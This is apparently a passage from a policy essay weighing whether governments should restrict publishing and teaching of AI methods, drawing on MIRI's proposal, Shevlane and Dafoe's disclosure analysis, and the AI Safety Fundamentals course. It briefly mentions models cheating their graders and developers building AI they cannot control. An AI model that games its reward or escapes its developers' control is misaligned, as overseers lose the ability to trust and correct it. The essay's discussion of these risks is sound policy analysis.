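A rule would slow the leaders only if it deprived them of other people's ideas. If a leading lab depended on outsiders as much as DeepSeek did and everyone stopped sharing, it would have less than a third of its usual supply of new methods until it rediscovered the rest. That would slow the lab seriously. Today's leaders would probably slow down less, because their rivals already keep their best methods secret and the leaders have learned to manage without them. They would still lose the work of universities and open-source developers. Barnett's catalogue doesn't cover closed labs, so it doesn't measure how much of that work they use.

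One can reasonably argue that a worldwide end to publishing new methods would slow everyone, including the leaders, but no comparable argument supports ending introductory courses unless the slowdown is meant to last for decades.

### Getting it somewhere else

Basic material is easy to find without a teacher. Stanford tells its students that code for many of the things they will write is already online. Banning future courses would also leave existing recordings and textbooks in circulation.

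A good teacher can still create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, by pointing students to the public material that matters most. But this mostly saves beginners time, which doesn't speed up frontier research by the same amount.

A student without a teacher can also ask an AI system. Stanford lets students ask chatbots conceptual questions but forbids using them to solve assignments, which suggests that chatbots can solve them. A company can limit what its own chatbot explains, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but not once people have downloaded the model's weights. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using the released models.

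AI systems may soon contribute more to AI development by doing research than by tutoring people. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. That judgement now looks out of date, at least for the best models, because Anthropic's AI already seems to be speeding up the company's research. People still direct the work, but once models can do most of it without them, a law restricting what professors teach would have little effect on how fast AI improves.

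New findings are harder to get elsewhere, but the delay is usually months. Outsiders took six months to reproduce GPT-2, and Scher and his colleagues at MIRI expect similar delays for Chinese companies and for anyone cut off from the frontier labs' research. These figures measure different things, since a company can match a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. None of them suggests that keeping a method secret would give a company a lead of several years.

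Researchers often use such figures to excuse publishing, on the grounds that someone else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because if everyone relied on this excuse, nobody would withhold anything. This is a good answer to an individual author, and it also supports a law over a voluntary norm, because a law can bind a whole field at once. But this reasoning doesn't help a country whose rivals keep publishing.

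### Does publishing help the defenders?

Some people defend open research by saying it helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed this idea from computer security, where it often works. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, its maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet.

Disclosure works less well in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete solution was for owners to stop using master keys. Disclosure works even less well in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make bombs but doesn't help its neighbour build a shelter.

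Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice, and no update can fix that habit. Software that detects AI-generated speech might help, but using it would mean monitoring ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance "in a significant fraction of cases".

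Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis helps supporters of restriction more than one might expect from academics writing about openness. But it covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so they say it can't settle publication policy by itself. They also had deliberate misuse in mind, while people who want to restrict AGI research mostly fear an accident, in which a developer builds something it can't control.

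In an appendix to their paper, they suggest how to extend the analysis to accidents, where the main defence is to repair the technology itself. Alignment researchers are trying to do this for misaligned AI, and they need much of the same knowledge as the people building it. Someone who wants to stop a model from cheating its grader, for example, has to understand reinforcement learning. The centrifuge is a poor analogy for most of what an AI course teaches, because the knowledge is useful to both groups.

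### Where safety researchers learn

Before 2020, people who wanted to work on AI safety usually had to read through an online forum or ask a researcher. A reading group in Cambridge kept losing newcomers who couldn't follow the discussion, while its experienced members grew tired of explaining the same ideas. Some of the people involved created an introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals. When they opened its second round to applicants online during the pandemic, 230 people from around the world applied.

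The course introduced thousands of technical people to alignment and helped policymakers learn about AI governance. Its organisers often heard that it had raised the standard of job interviews at leading alignment organisations. About three-quarters of participants finished it, compared with roughly a fifth on many large online courses.

This is decent evidence that a course can help to build a research field, but it isn't proof. The applicants were already interested, so some would have entered the field without the course. The organisers' impressions also can't replace data on how many graduates went into safety and how many ended up making models more capable.

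Some people worried that the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire more people to build it. The organisers answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT one more course drew very little extra attention to AGI. The second answer is better, because applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they are interested in safety, and even sincere applicants can change their minds.

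A government could try to avoid the harm by exempting safety courses, but if the ordinary courses closed, the exempt ones would have few students who could use what they learned. AI Safety Fundamentals, for example, took about 40 hours over eight weeks, which is far too little to teach machine learning as well. Participants who went on to technical work had to learn that elsewhere, mostly from the same kinds of courses and materials as everyone else.

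The loss could easily outweigh the gain. As the earlier arithmetic on delays showed, slowing AI down gives safety researchers more time only if safety work slows less than capability progress. Suppose a teaching ban leaves both fields with a fifth fewer people. Suppose also that safety work depends entirely on people, while capability progress depends equally on people and computing power, and so varies with the square root of each. Then capability progress falls to

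√0.8 ≈ 89%

of its former pace, but safety work falls to 80%. The ban would leave safety further behind than before. To do any good, it would have to cost the safety field less than 11% of its people while costing the other field 20%.

These numbers are invented, and safety researchers need chips too. But the direction seems right, because the companies building the most advanced AI have the most computing power and can replace missing staff with AI agents more easily than a small safety group can.

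A narrow rule would harm public understanding less than a broad one. Voters don't need the details of a new training method to decide whether they want superintelligence, but independent experts may need them to judge whether a company's safety claims are true. Shevlane and Dafoe mention this kind of scrutiny as a benefit of openness that the field should try to keep.

### Drawing the line

The last assignment in the Stanford course shows how hard the fourth premise would be to satisfy. In the main part, students use reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics. In an optional part, they train a model to be safer, for example with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers. A government that wanted to ban one part and keep the other would have to split a single assignment. Direct preference optimisation itself can teach a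 model to refuse to help with a weapon or to write more useful code.

Officials would make mistakes even with a clear rule. Suppose 1,000 lecturers submit their courses for review, 10 of them plan to teach something prohibited, and officials judge each course correctly 95% of the time. They will catch 9 or 10 of the offenders and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five out of six flagged lecturers will have done nothing wrong.

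Others would drop lawful material to avoid being flagged, especially if they could go to prison for a mistake. A lecturer who isn't sure whether a method is "prohibited" loses very little by leaving it out, and students never find out what they missed. Scher and colleagues hope their research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions must be "somewhat broad within AI". Some of the damage within AI would fall on safety research.

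Students could also learn from foreign teachers. If the United States closed the Stanford course, a university in another country could record a similar one, and American students could watch it unless the government censored the internet. A treaty would restrict teaching only in the countries that signed it, and other countries could hire the lecturers who had lost their jobs.

A rule aimed at a few companies' newest methods would be much easier to enforce than one on teaching. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so ending the funding and publication of dangerous work would deter many of them without surveillance. Governments could also pay them to do something else. An international centre founded in 1994 paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills. Paying a few thousand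 specialists would be cheap compared with what AI companies spend on chips, and far less intrusive than checking what millions of people teach or study.

### The best case for restriction

The proposal makes most sense as part of a long prohibition. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to halt for twenty years, inspectors know where almost all the chips are, and nobody may train a model above the cap. Better methods are then the main route to superintelligence, and a few hundred people know the most advanced ones. If one of them publicly explained an efficient enough method, others could use it on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

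The first premise is far stronger in this world than in ours, although it depends on how quickly methods would improve under the cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured progress in pretraining methods between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes: the switch to transformers from an older design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both grows with the scale of training. Some of the apparent progress in methods may therefore come from developers using more computing power every year, and that part would stop if they couldn't.

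A cap could last much longer if some of the progress in efficiency depends on growing scale. Scher and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year, which makes them a hundred times as efficient in 4.2 years. If half of that progress (counted in doublings) came from growing scale and stopped when scale stopped growing, the same gain would take 8.4 years. If four-fifths did, it would take 21 years, and the cap might stay effective throughout the halt with little need for secrecy.

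Supporters have two good replies. Barnett points out that researchers with little computing power would probably look for different methods that work well on a few chips. People also learn from far less data than AI models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods remain to be found. The evidence about past methods is partly extrapolated and covers only pretraining, so it can't rule out such a discovery.

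Under the long halt, the second premise holds only for methods that are still secret when the halt begins or are discovered later, and only if they stay secret throughout. If an outsider has a 5% chance each year of discovering a method independently, the chance is 14% over three years but 64% over twenty. If the law cut research to a tenth of its former level and the yearly chance fell to 0.5%, the chance over twenty years would be less than 10%. Most of the protection therefore comes from stopping the research. A ban on teaching helps keep a known method from spreading further, but it can't stop anyone from discovering the method again.

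A long halt makes the third premise harder to defend as applied to basic teaching. The halt is meant to give people time to solve alignment, but many of today's alignment researchers would retire before it ended, so universities would have to train their successors in machine learning. Keeping a few new methods secret would do much less harm if some alignment researchers were allowed to study them, but MIRI's draft doesn't guarantee that access.

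A long halt would not make classrooms easier to police. Inspectors could watch the few hundred people who know the newest methods much more easily than they could watch classrooms, although over twenty years some of those people would change jobs, fall out with their employers or move abroad.
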